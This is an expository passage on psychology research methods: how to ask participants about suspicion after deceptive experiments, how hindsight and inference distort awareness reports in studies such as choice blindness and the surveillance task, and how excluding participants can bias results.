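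For example, Sandra, Segal and colleagues tested in *Inform and do no harm* (2025) whether a workshop on ADHD would lead healthy young adults to think they had the disorder, and whether a short lesson on the power of negative expectations would prevent this. They told the 215 participants that the study was about the quality of health workshops. A week after the workshop, at the end of the last questionnaire, they told participants that the study had another element they hadn't mentioned. Participants had to guess what it was, explain their reasoning, and say when they had started to have doubts. The researchers explained the study's purpose only after participants had answered these questions.

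This makes honesty easier, because the researchers have already said that they held something back, and the participant no longer has to choose between being polite and being truthful. She also has to say for herself what they held back. "You wanted to see whether we'd start thinking we had ADHD, because you asked me about it again at the end" is much better evidence of suspicion than a yes to "Were you suspicious?", and her reasons indicate where the idea came from. If a participant still has no idea after being invited to guess, that is also more convincing evidence that she suspected nothing than silence in answer to a vague question.

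In exchange, researchers lose the chance to find out whether participants suspected anything. They also prompt everyone to work out an answer, and people who hadn't suspected anything can still guess well. In this study, even the people whose workshop was about sleep had answered questions about ADHD symptoms, so they could have worked out the researchers' interest from the questionnaires. The preprint's results are reassuring about what happens when researchers admit to a deception, but asking participants to guess after the admission gives them a different task.

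The question about when the doubts began also assumes that the participant had doubts. Participants who never doubted anything need a way to say so.

Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* has experimenters probe gently for suspicions before revealing the deception in stages. The two approaches combine well if experimenters ask the open questions first, then follow the Mills procedure, and record the answers to each separately. In a control group with nothing hidden, though, "we left something out" would be a lie. Experimenters could instead say "in some versions of this study, we left something out," which is true for everyone but gives participants less reason to feel they can speak freely.

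### Four questions rewritten

The table shows four leading questions, each with a more neutral version. The first is adapted from Page, the second is an item that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, the third is invented, and the fourth turns the last step of Sandra and colleagues' procedure into a question.

| Leading version | More neutral version |
| --- | --- |
| Did you ever think the real purpose was different from what I told you? | What did you think the study was about while you were taking part? If your idea changed, what did it change to? |
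| "While chatting, I was aware that my conversation partner was trying to persuade me." (Agree or disagree) | What did your conversation partner seem to be trying to do? (Explain both sides; find out my opinion; make me more favourable to the policy; make me less favourable; keep me talking; none of these; don't know) |
| Do you remember the label saying that the messages were AI-generated? | Which of these, if any, did you see before the chat? (A time limit; an AI label; a sponsor's name; a privacy warning; none of these; can't remember) |
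| When did you start to doubt what we told you? | Did you doubt anything we told you? (No; yes, while I was taking part; only since these questions began; not sure) |

The leading version of the first question suggests that the stated purpose was false. Page reasonably asked a similar question only after an open question about the purpose. The neutral version still hints that people's ideas may have changed, but it doesn't mention deception.

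The second question contains the answer, so the participant only has to agree with it. Participants rated this item 5.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. However, all of them had talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and a third had read its instructions, so the average can't show how many people would agree after an ordinary conversation. In the neutral version, persuasion is one of several possibilities. If the chatbot argued for the policy and a participant says it was trying to make them less favourable, they may have felt some pressure or guessed, but they didn't identify the aim.

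The phrase "the label" in the third question implies that there was one. The neutral version lists the label among decoys that nobody saw, such as the privacy warning, to identify people who too readily claim to remember things.

Decoy explanations have to be believable, but participants may then choose them over the correct one. Penner (1976), in *Attitude Change by Tachistoscopic Pairings of Complex Pictorial Stimuli*, ran two conditioning experiments with pairs of briefly flashed pictures. In a multiple-choice test afterwards, participants believed some of the bogus explanations more often than the correct one. The cover story had already suggested these explanations, which made them easier to believe. Some participants could also state the purpose and the pairings but couldn't pick out the pairings when they saw the pictures again. They may have grasped the general idea without remembering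 the details, or they may have got it from the test.

The last rewrite no longer assumes the participant had doubts. Its third option also gives people who became suspicious during the interview an accurate answer. If the only options are yes and no, some of them will say yes, and the researcher will record a suspicion that the questions created.

The questions should appear in the order of the table, one per page and without a back button, so that nobody can read about the AI label and then revise the first answer. A separate box at the end lets people add something they really remembered late without changing their earlier answers. The software should also shuffle the substantive options in each list so that the true one doesn't benefit from its position.

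Researchers can also measure how much suspicion their own questions create. They can ask a random half of the participants the open question first and the other half the specific questions first, then compare how many in each half mention persuasion in the open answer. If more people mention it after the specific questions, those questions may have reminded some of them of something real and given others the idea. Among people who talked to a chatbot with no hidden aim, such a difference can only come from the questions.

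## Can people say afterwards what they noticed at the time?

People can answer a neutral question honestly and still be wrong, because they have to reconstruct what they noticed from what is in their mind when the experimenter asks. They may remember the moment itself, but by then they also know what they did, how the session ended and what the questions have mentioned, and they can't easily tell a memory from a conclusion they drew later. Because of this *retrospective reconstruction*, they can deny noticing something they have forgotten, or claim to have noticed something they only worked out later.

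### Defending a choice they never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which one they found more attractive. They then showed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap the photographs, so people saw the face they had turned down. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they seemed to accept the face and explained why they had picked it. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and many take it as evidence that people have little insight into their own choices.

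The 13% includes only *concurrent* reports, made on the spot. Nobody had asked the participants to mention anything odd, so someone who saw the swap and said nothing would count as blind. Researchers can also count *retrospective* reports, in which people say after the session that they noticed. These were rare in the 2005 experiment too, but Grassi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because unfamiliar black-and-white faces are easy to forget.

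To find out how many people notice and say nothing, Grassi and colleagues ran the task on a computer with colour photographs. Each of the 41 participants saw 30 pairs and picked the picture they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. In 8 trials, the computer then showed the other picture for five seconds before the participant explained the choice aloud. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly revealing questions:

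1. Did you notice anything special about the experiment?
2. (After explaining the swaps.) Did you notice or suspect them, and how many?
3. Did you say anything about them? If not, why not, and what did you say instead?
4. Here are all 30 pairs. Which ones did we swap?

Participants had spoken up about 185 of the 328 swaps (56%), but they picked out 277 (84%) on the final sheet. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass without comment. They wrongly marked only about 3% of the other pairs. The ten people who had never mentioned a swap did as well on the sheet as everyone else.

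Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who had spoken up only some of the time usually explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key. One of the silent participants was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and said things like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for choosing the picture anyway. Eight of the ten said they too had justified the picture in front of them. An experimenter who heard only the justifications would probably have taken them for confabulation, but these people seem to have been politely going along with the task.

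They also gave their reasons for keeping quiet in retrospect, choosing them from a list after learning about the swaps. The remarks people made during the session are better evidence. At the second swap, one participant said it was the second time they had been shown a picture they hadn't selected, so they had noticed the first swap without mentioning it. Thirty of the 41 also described the swaps in answer to the open question, before anyone had told them about any.

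The 84% from the final sheet is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a woman chose a harbour, didn't notice that the computer showed her a forest instead, and praised the forest's greenery. On the sheet she sees both pictures, still prefers the harbour, and remembers talking about greenery. Because she now knows that the computer swapped some pairs, she correctly concludes that this was one of them, even though she noticed nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have affected the answers. The low rate of wrong marks doesn't rule them out, because someone who reasons this way will usually be correct.

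### Forgetting within one session

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original, and 23 new participants. They spoke up about 110 of 184 swaps (60%), slightly more often than people had with the photographs. But on the final sheet they identified only 53% of the swaps they had pointed out, compared with 86% in the first experiment. They may have remembered objecting without remembering which faces they had objected to. Of their 124 marks, 44 were on pairs the computer hadn't swapped. How often people miss swaps they had pointed out, or mark pairs that weren't swapped, depends heavily on how memorable the pictures are.

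The swaps that people pointed out are useful because the researchers know that someone noticed them. They give a hit rate for the sheet, and the wrongly marked pairs give a false-alarm rate. Together these allow an estimate of how many of the *unreported* swaps people had noticed, using the formula from the wine study, p = (R − F) / (H − F):

| | Photographs | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported swaps identified on the sheet (*H*) | 86.5% | 52.7% |
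| Unswapped pairs wrongly marked (*F*) | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Unreported swaps identified on the sheet (*R*) | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Estimated share of unreported swaps that people noticed (*p*) | 96% | 47% |

Grassi and colleagues simply count every unreported swap that people identified later, which gives 65.5% across the two experiments. The estimates in the table correct for forgetting and guessing, but they rest on two doubtful assumptions. People probably remember a swap better if they complained about it, in which case the true shares are higher. They may also mark swaps they never noticed, as the woman with the harbour did, which would make the true shares lower.

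The face experiment also provides a rare test of an open-ended question. Before the debriefing, only 11 of the 20 people who answered it mentioned the swaps. Yet recordings from the task showed that all but one of the 23 participants had noticed at least one swap. So at least eight of the nine people who didn't mention the swaps had noticed at least one, and the question identified only a little over half of those who had noticed. After the debriefing, all 22 people who answered said they had noticed. Nearly all of them were telling the truth, though without the recordings a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the rise from 55% to 100% as hindsight.

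### What the pupils add

Pupils widen when people are surprised, and Grassi and colleagues measured pupil size while participants looked at the picture, before they said anything. In both experiments, the pupils widened more after a swap than after the correct picture, even when the participant did not mention the swap.

This is consistent with silent noticing but doesn't prove it. In the face experiment, pupils widened about as much for swaps that people never reported, even on the final sheet, as for those they reported on the spot. In the photograph experiment, the difference wasn't significant for such swaps, but there were only 16 usable trials. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or pupils may respond to a mismatch that the person never consciously recognises. An earlier pupil study also found widening in unreported trials, which its authors attributed to mental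 effort in people who were unaware of the swap. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need swaps that they knew nobody had noticed, and neither experiment had any.

A simple cut-off for pupil size correctly classified individual trials as swapped or unswapped 61% to 66% of the time, but it did no better than chance at predicting whether people would object.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive. What people said in the session and before the debriefing makes a very strong case that many participants in this task noticed swaps and kept quiet, but it's much less clear how far that explains the 13% from 2005. The 2005 participants had no computer to blame and no key they might have pressed by mistake, and the person they would have had to contradict had just performed a convincing magic trick. They also had only three swaps each. With eight swaps, people have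 more time to become sure, and in the photograph experiment the odds of speaking up nearly doubled with each swap. Only 10 people objected to the first swap, though 31 later picked it out on the sheet.

### Did they do it on purpose?

People may also misremember their own intentions. Psychologists have argued about this for over a decade in connection with the *affect misattribution procedure*, a test that is supposed to reveal attitudes people can't or won't report. A typical version goes like this:

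1. A picture, such as a face, flashes up for a tenth of a second.
2. After a brief blank, a Chinese character appears for another tenth of a second, and then a pattern covers it.
3. The participant, who can't read Chinese, decides whether the character is more or less pleasant than average.

People tend to rate characters as more pleasant after a picture of a baby than after one of a snake, even when told to ignore the picture. The usual explanation is that the picture produces a quick good or bad feeling, which people mistake for a reaction to the character. Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005), in *An inkblot for attitudes*, found that warning people about the bias didn't reduce it. They suspected that people couldn't correct for the influence because they didn't believe they were experiencing it.

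Bar-Anan and Nosek (2012), in *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects*, asked people afterwards. In one of their four studies, 354 volunteers did the task with Black and White faces and then answered "Did you intentionally rate the face pictures instead of the drawings?" The effect in the table is the average size of the difference between how often people answered "pleasant" after a face and after a plain grey rectangle, regardless of which was higher.

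| Answer | Share of people | Size of the effect | Correlation with stated racial attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 51% | 0.11 | .04 |
| Usually no | 26% | 0.18 | .44 |
| Sometimes | 16% | 0.21 | .25 |
| Usually yes | 4% | 0.40 | .76 |
| Yes | 3% | 0.38 | .76 |

The people who said they had rated the faces on purpose showed by far the largest effects. The 0.11 for those who said they never did is about what random variation alone would produce in someone the faces didn't affect, because each rate comes from only 24 trials and the measure ignores direction. These people did answer "pleasant" more often after Black faces than after White ones, which is some sign of an influence, but the difference was only three percentage points.

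Participants gave these answers after the task, so the answers may not show that the test works mainly on people who disobey the instructions, although that is the obvious reading. Someone whose feelings about the faces had unintentionally influenced her ratings might notice that she kept pressing "pleasant" after faces she liked, and conclude that she must have meant to.

Bar-Anan and Nosek tested a simpler version of this idea, in which people infer the answer from their attitudes alone. For some participants, they showed the character for two seconds instead of a tenth of a second. The effect fell from 0.18 to 0.14, and people also reported less intentional rating, although the longer display had not affected their attitudes. So the reports reflect something that happened during the task. This might be a real intention, since people who can see the character properly have less reason to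 rate the face instead. But it might equally be the pattern in people's own responses, which the longer display had weakened.

### Inventing an intention

In *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure* (2013), Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues used three experiments to argue that participants made up their intentions after the fact.

In the first, people with larger effects were more likely to say that they had rated the pictures on purpose, but also more likely to say that the pictures had influenced them *unintentionally*. The paper calls these reports incoherent. They suggest that people who show a strong effect will agree to more than one explanation of it. But the task has dozens of trials, so a person could rate the picture on purpose in some and try to ignore it in others.

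In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether to rate the pictures or the characters, and the results differed systematically. Deliberately rating the pictures therefore differs from what people usually do in the task. This is better evidence than people's recollections because the researchers controlled what people intended to rate. However, it can't rule out that some people deliberately rate the pictures in an ordinary session.

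The third let people pass whenever they felt that the picture was influencing them, and this did not reduce the effect. If people had noticed the influence as it happened and used the option, passing should have removed many of the affected trials. However, Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023), in *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness*, repeated the comparison and found a significantly smaller effect when people could skip trials. That fits the view that people recognise at least some of the influence in time to do something about it.

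The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. In *Misattribution of Claims*, Bar-Anan and Nosek complain that the reply misdescribed their position. They had presented real and illusory intention as two possible explanations, and they prefer the illusory one, partly because it's more interesting. They also point out that stronger attitudes might make people more motivated to express them, so a link between strong attitudes and reported intentions fits either explanation.

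Researchers also disagree about what an accurate report would be. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* describes three preregistered experiments in which slightly different response options cancelled or even reversed the effect. It attributes this to people simplifying the task to "Is it pleasant, yes or no?" and using the picture as a hint, with a nice picture meaning yes. Someone who does this could truthfully deny that the picture changed how she *felt* about the character, even though she used it to choose her answer.

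### Asking after every trial

If the trouble is that people look back on the whole session and make up a story, asking sooner should help. Hughes and colleagues asked after every trial whether the picture had influenced the response. The effect was much larger in trials where people said the picture had influenced them. They concluded that the effect depends largely on people being aware of the influence.

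But a few seconds is enough time to draw an inference. Suppose a participant sees a picture of a puppy and then rates the character as pleasant. When the question appears, she sees that her rating matches the puppy and says yes, she was influenced. If the two hadn't matched, she would have said no. She can answer this way without any insight into what went on in her head.

Another team tested this in seven experiments with 2,350 people. In one experiment, participants also saw pictures alongside an earlier participant's answers, and judged whether each picture had influenced that person. They said yes more often when the answer matched the picture, just as they did for themselves, although they had no access to the other person's mind. In another experiment, participants saw the picture only after they had responded, so it could not have influenced them, but they still said yes more often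 when their answer matched it.

The wording of the response options also affected how often people reported being influenced. When people had to press a key to say that they were influenced, they did so in 43% of matching trials and 20% of mismatching ones. When they had to press it to say that they were *not* influenced, reports of influence rose to 65% and 38%.

These habits can produce a convincing result even when there is no real influence. In 200 trials, half with pleasant and half with unpleasant pictures, about 100 answers will match the picture by luck if the pictures have no effect. If people report influence in 43 of the matching trials and 20 of the others, 68% of the answers in the "influenced" trials match, which looks like an effect of 36 percentage points (68 − 32). In the remaining trials only 42% match, which looks like an effect of −17 points. A researcher would wrongly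 conclude that awareness greatly changed the pictures' influence.

The seven experiments show that people can produce these reports by inference, but not that they always do. Someone might use inference when judging a stranger and real introspection when judging herself, and reach similar answers. Still, the results mean that a larger effect in the "influenced" trials does not prove that people felt the influence at the time.

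Questions asked right after each trial can also miss awareness. In *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, Vinnikova, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave people aged 60 and over a version of the task with abstract paintings in place of Chinese characters. After each of 90 trials, the first 29 participants had five seconds to press "6" if they felt that the picture had influenced them. None of them ever pressed it. The researchers questioned 20 of these participants, simplified the prompt and replaced the "6" key with the space bar. In the next group of 27 people, reports of influence were common.

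The groups also differed in education: 72% of the first had no more than primary schooling, against 11% of the second. The new prompt may therefore not account for all of the improvement. But some 2,600 consecutive non-responses probably had more to do with the "6" key than with awareness. Because doing nothing counted as a "no", the researchers could not distinguish people who felt no influence from people who were confused, tired or too slow. Requiring a key press for either answer would have exposed the problem immediately.

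### What asking sooner costs

The simplest remedy is to ask people at the end when the thought first occurred to them, as Page did. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help with people who have mistaken an inference for a memory, because they will also misremember when they had the thought.

It helps to ask people what they did about what they noticed, because somebody can check a claim such as "I asked the experimenter whether I'd pressed the wrong key." In the photograph experiment, participants estimated that they had spoken up about 4.2 times on average, and the recordings show 4.5. But people who notice and do nothing leave no record.

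Shortening the delay mainly protects against forgetting. How short it must be depends on the material, since people lost track of nearly half of the swapped faces within a single session but remembered most of the photographs. A long task could be split into parts with a few questions after each, though the answers to later rounds then come from people who know what the researcher is interested in. (Replaying a transcript may also jog people's memories, but it gives them more to infer from.)

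A *concurrent probe*, a question asked during the task, leaves participants the least time to forget what they noticed. Its major disadvantage is that it can alert them to the influence the researcher hopes they will notice unaided. A participant who has read "Did the picture influence you?" goes through every later trial having been prompted to think about influence. This may not matter much in the affect misattribution procedure, because even explicit warnings left the effect intact. It would matter more for a hidden influence that works only while people aren't thinking about it.

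The researcher can measure this damage by leaving a random group unprobed and comparing how the two groups behave. A cleaner design is to interrupt each person only once, at a random moment, and ignore anything they say about awareness afterwards, so that every answer used comes from someone no earlier question has alerted. This design needs a much larger sample. Estimating a 20% rate of noticing to within five percentage points takes about 250 people per moment, so five moments would take more than 1,200 people, compared with 250 for a single interview at the end.

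In *thinking aloud*, participants say whatever is going through their minds while they work, much as DeNike's participants did on paper, and the researcher listens for signs that they have noticed something. The researcher asks no specific questions and never mentions influence, so a remark like "why does this keep coming up?" is hard to explain as a reaction to a question. But talking takes attention away from the task and may make people more reflective than usual, and some may guess that the researcher wants to hear suspicions. Silence is also hard to interpret. Ten participants in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap, even though they were already explaining their choices aloud.

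None of these methods rules out inference, because people can infer an answer within seconds. The most useful check for inference is to show outsiders what a participant saw and did, and ask them whether the participant was influenced. If the outsiders' answers follow the same pattern as the participants' own, the researcher has no grounds for thinking the participants knew something the outsiders didn't. If participants can pick out influenced responses that outsiders can't, they are probably drawing on something they noticed at the time.

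## What goes wrong when participants are sorted or excluded by their answers?

Researchers have to decide what to do with participants who say they noticed something. The usual options are to drop them, to analyse them separately, or to keep everyone if those who noticed and those who didn't seem to behave alike. Sorting participants by wrong answers can make an effect appear where none exists, and dropping participants can do the same even when every answer is accurate.

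### How often researchers ask, and what they report

Daniel Barrett, Steven Neuberg and Carol Luce reviewed 1,130 studies published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* between 2000 and 2022 for *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 75% of the studies reported deception, but only 12% reported a suspicion probe. Of the studies with a probe, 77% gave its results and 30% discussed scoring, though often only by mentioning that the researchers had scored the answers. Among studies that used deception, 13% reported a probe, compared with 31% in an earlier count of the journal's 1979 volume.

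David Chester and Emily Lasko found even fewer in the same journal's 2017 issues, where a probe followed 31 of 348 manipulations (9%). None of the papers described the procedure in detail. Five of the probes led to exclusions, but the papers didn't explain why those participants were judged suspicious enough to exclude.

In a survey of 147 social psychologists that Barrett's team ran in 2000, however, 52% of those who used deception said they used suspicion probes. The team suggests that either the respondents exaggerated or many papers leave the probes out. But the survey figure is a share of researchers, not of studies as in the review. If 52% of researchers used a probe in a quarter of their deceptive studies, 13% of those studies would have one, even if nobody exaggerated or left anything out.

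If papers do fail to report suspicion probes, that is a serious problem. A researcher who asks about suspicion can analyse the data with and without the suspicious participants, and so has two chances of finding a significant result. Readers who don't know about the probe can't tell that the researcher could choose between the two analyses.

### Attitudes formed without awareness

The choice of exclusion rule matters a great deal in the *surveillance task*. Olson and Fazio (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, designed this task to test whether conditioning can change attitudes without awareness, which Page had denied. Participants watched a stream of words and pictures over 430 trials of 1.5 seconds each, and pressed a key whenever a particular Pokémon appeared. Among the distractors, two unfamiliar Pokémon each appeared 20 times, one beside something pleasant,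 such as puppies or the word "excellent", and the other beside something unpleasant, such as a cockroach or the word "terrible".

Afterwards, participants liked the first Pokémon slightly more than the second. In the second of two experiments, 56 women also filled out a funnel questionnaire. The first question was whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, and the last was about the words and images that had appeared with the two Pokémon. Six mentioned at least one of the pairings in answer to the last question. Olson and Fazio dropped these six, which didn't affect the significance of the results. They concluded that attitudes can form without awareness of the pairings.

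Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the study with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, including Olson's. Olson and Fazio advised on the design and approved it. After the task, participants repeatedly chose which of two images they preferred, then answered open questions much like the original ones. The researchers then told them that some participants had seen one character only with positive items and another only with negative items. They asked participants whether this had happened to them, and which character had appeared with which kind of item.

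The researchers dropped about 2% of participants for making too many errors in the task, which left 1,450. They then applied four rules for excluding people who were aware of the pairings. The effect is how much the remaining participants preferred the Pokémon paired with pleasant items, measured in standard deviations.

| Rule | Who counts as aware | Excluded as aware | Effect among the rest (95% interval) |
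| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pairings | Correctly described both pairings in the open answers | 110 (7.6%) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Any pairing | Mentioned any systematic pairing in the open answers | 443 (30.6%) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Yes | Said yes when the question described the pairings | 695 (47.9%) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
| Yes, and which | Also identified both characters correctly, without just guessing | 390 (26.9%) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

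The effect was significant only under the both-pairings rule, which Moran and colleagues treat as the original criterion. The 2001 paper describes a stricter criterion, which those six women met by mentioning just one pairing in answer to the last question. The replication included a similar question, but Olson and Fazio recommended leaving it out of the scoring.

The four estimates did not differ significantly from one another (p = .43), so they don't show that the effect depends on the rule. Olson and Fazio therefore called the result an "unqualified replication". They pointed out that the effect under the both-pairings rule was in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories. They also argued that the other rules can exclude people who were unaware but used their new attitudes to guess the answer.

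This objection is strongest against the yes-and-which rule. A woman who has come to like a Pokémon without knowing why may assume, when asked, that it was the one with the pleasant pictures. If she is fairly confident, the rule removes her. Another woman who likes the other Pokémon and reasons the same way gets the answer wrong and stays in. The rule would then remove people with the predicted preference and keep people with the opposite one, which biases the estimate downwards. The objection is much weaker against the any-pairing rule, because few people would spontaneously write that one character kept appearing with nice things just because they liked that character.

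### The partly aware participants

Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect under the both-pairings rule came largely from people who had noticed something. Someone who described only one pairing, mixed up the two characters, or wrote that certain things went together without saying which were pleasant still counted as unaware under that rule. Kurdi and colleagues put these people in a group of their own:

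- The 110 fully aware people showed an effect of 0.31.
- The 333 partly aware people showed an effect of 0.36.
- The 1,007 people who mentioned no pairing showed an effect of 0.05, which was not significant.

A quarter of the people whom the both-pairings rule counted as unaware were partly aware. On these figures, that quarter contributed about 70% of the group's effect (333 × 0.36 ≈ 120, compared with 1,007 × 0.05 ≈ 50 for the rest).

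The three groups differed significantly (p = .002). The earlier comparison between rules had not shown this difference because its samples overlapped. The both-pairings and any-pairing samples shared the 1,007 people who mentioned no pairing, so their estimates were bound to be similar.

Kurdi and colleagues also excluded everyone who counted as aware under any of the four rules. The effect among the remaining 665 people was 0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10. This is good evidence against an effect of 0.20, the average in earlier published studies, but it doesn't rule out a very small one. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 23 to 1 under a standard assumption about how large effects tend to be, but by only 1.6 to 1 under an assumption better suited to small effects.

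People also answered inconsistently. Of the 443 people who had mentioned a pairing in the open answers, 90 didn't say yes when the researchers described the pairings to them. Another 342 people said yes to the description but hadn't mentioned a pairing in the open answers. Since everyone saw the pairings, the experiment can't show how many of these 342 had noticed them and how many just agreed.

The laboratories also excluded very different shares of their participants under the any-pairing rule, from 15% to 74%, although they all used the same program and coding instructions. Students at some laboratories may have noticed more than students at others, but it seems at least as likely that the raters interpreted vague answers differently.

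### Why people who score zero may still be aware

The misclassification in the surveillance task is an example of a more general problem. Some people who notice an influence still get a low awareness score, and if most participants noticed it, many of the low scorers will be people who noticed.

The size of the problem depends on the measure's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In the simplest case, the best estimate of someone's true score is

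expected true score = average score + reliability × (observed score − average score).

Suppose awareness scores average 1, a true score of 0 means no awareness, and reliability is 0.5. Someone who scores 0 then has an expected true score of 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5. So the people the researcher calls unaware are, on average, half as aware as the whole sample. If the effect is proportional to true awareness, they also show half the average effect, and the researcher will report an influence without awareness even though people with no awareness show no effect.

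With a reliability of 0.8, the expected true score falls to 0.2. It reaches 0 only if the measure is perfectly reliable or the average score is 0.

This is *regression to the mean*: people selected for an extreme score on an imperfect measure tend to score less extremely when measured again. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) simulated 200 people. He gave each person an amount of knowledge, then calculated a performance score and a much noisier awareness score from it. People with no knowledge would perform at zero on average. Shanks then kept only those whose awareness score was zero or lower, as many experimenters do. Their performance averaged 64, compared with 101 for everyone. An experimenter could have reported these data as impressive unconscious learning, even though the simulation included none.

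Shanks found the same pattern in real data. In an experiment he had run with Smyth, 40 people searched for a letter T among Ls. Some arrangements recurred, and people found the T about 81 milliseconds faster in those than in new ones. They then saw the recurring arrangements without the T and had to say which quarter of the screen it belonged in.

In the first half of this test, 14 people did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. These apparently unaware people had been 116 milliseconds faster on the recurring arrangements. If they had known nothing, they should have stayed at chance in the second half, but their scores rose by 8 percentage points. Practice probably doesn't explain the rise, because the scores of people who did well in the first half fell by about the same amount. The correlation between the two halves was only .37, so the score from a single half was a poor measure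 of a person's awareness.

A yes-or-no interview has the same problem. Suppose 40 of 100 participants noticed an influence, but only half of them say so in the interview, and nobody falsely reports noticing it. The researcher excludes 20 people and calls the other 80 unaware, but 20 of those 80 noticed it.

Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept this criticism but warn against judging a measure by its reliability alone. They checked 18 experiments on unconscious processing, and only four had awareness measures with a reliability of at least 0.7. But if nobody in an experiment noticed anything, participants don't really differ in awareness, and the measure's reliability will be close to zero however good it is. Low reliability is more worrying when the average score shows that some people did notice.

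Yaron and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how large an effect misclassified people alone could produce. It removes the effect from the data of people who are almost certainly unaware, randomly varies everyone's awareness score to simulate measurement error, and applies the original exclusion rule. This process is repeated many times. An effect counts as real only if it is larger than 95% of the effects that arise this way. When they applied the correction to five effects previously reported as significant, two met this standard.

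The correction needs an awareness test with a known chance level and many trials. For example, a two-choice test needs 213 trials to have a 90% chance of identifying someone whose true accuracy is 60%. A funnel interview can't meet these requirements because it usually includes each question only once.

An interviewer can more easily follow Shanks's advice to use two independent measures, one to select people who seem unaware and another to check how aware they are. For example, open questions could select them, and a forced choice could test whether they still know more than people who had nothing to notice. The two measures must not share errors, however, and someone who hides her suspicion on the first measure may well hide it on the second.

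### Dropping people from a randomised experiment

Excluding suspicious participants can bias a study's results even if the probe identifies them perfectly. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike on average. If the treatment makes a certain kind of person suspicious and the researcher drops those people, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people read a message in favour of a new tax and 100 others read about gardening. The message changes nobody's opinion. In each group, half the people are trusting and rate the tax at 70 out of 100, and half are sceptical and rate it at 50. The message makes 30 of the sceptics suspicious, and all 30 say so. Nobody is suspicious of the gardening text.

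| | Message | Gardening text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting people (rating 70) | 50 | 50 |
| Sceptical people (rating 50) | 50 | 50 |
| Average rating, everyone | 60 | 60 |
| Sceptics dropped as suspicious | 30 | 0 |
| Average rating after exclusions | 64.3 | 60 |

The exclusions alone produced a 4.3-point effect, even though the message did nothing. Statisticians call this *post-treatment bias* because the researcher selects people by something the treatment affected. This bias can also hide a real effect. If the people whose opinions change most are also the ones who notice the persuasion, dropping them makes the message look weaker than it was.

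Dropping equal numbers from both groups doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Thirty trusting people might find the gardening text suspiciously pointless, and excluding them would make the bias even larger. To make the groups comparable, the researcher would have to remove the control participants who would have become suspicious if they had read the message, but no interview can identify them because they never read it.

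Researchers can safely exclude people based on information recorded before the treatment, such as whether they had taken part in a similar study. If suspicion arises later, researchers should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group for the main analysis. They can report the results without the suspicious participants as a secondary analysis.

### Does suspicion change what people do?

Keeping suspicious participants in the sample can also distort the results if they behave differently from the rest. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones. In 10 of them, suspicious participants conformed less, and the difference was medium to large where its size could be calculated. The other four found no significant difference.

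The obvious explanation is that people feel less pressure from a group if they think its members are actors. But in these studies, researchers asked about suspicion afterwards, and people who resisted the group may have admitted suspicion more readily than people who gave in. Independent-minded people may also be more suspicious and less conformist. If some suspicious people kept quiet, however, researchers counted them as unsuspicious, and the true difference in conformity may be larger than the measured one.

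The experiments that planted a suspicion in advance avoid this problem, and in those a specific tip-off was more likely to change behaviour than a general warning. Past experience with deception can also matter. In 1971, Page and Scheidt tried three times to reproduce the "weapons effect", in which the presence of weapons makes people more aggressive. They succeeded only once, with people who had taken part in a deception experiment within the previous month. Researchers who defended the effect suggested that the attempts might have failed because participants weren't naive about deception. The two sides drew opposite conclusions about the effect, but both thought experience with deception could alter the result.

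Hertwig and Ortmann also describe a mock jury study in which one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure, much like the fake seizure in a famous experiment on whether bystanders help. Three of the other five said they had wondered whether it was genuine, and two bystanders looked for hidden observers even while they were helping. The only person who went to help promptly had never taken a psychology course. Five bystanders are too few to establish much, but if this had been a study of helping, the researchers might have mistaken suspicion for indifference.

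In other tasks, suspicion seems to make little difference. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) describes two online experiments in which people could earn money by lying about coin flips (927 people) or a die roll (1,209 people). Some participants learned the true purpose, some got an incomplete description and some a false one. In the die experiment, the researchers told a further group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns", to make them suspicious. This raised their suspicion but didn't make them noticeably more or less honest. In the coin experiment, suspicious people were 4 percentage points more likely to report a winning flip, but in the die experiment suspicion was unrelated to the reported winnings.

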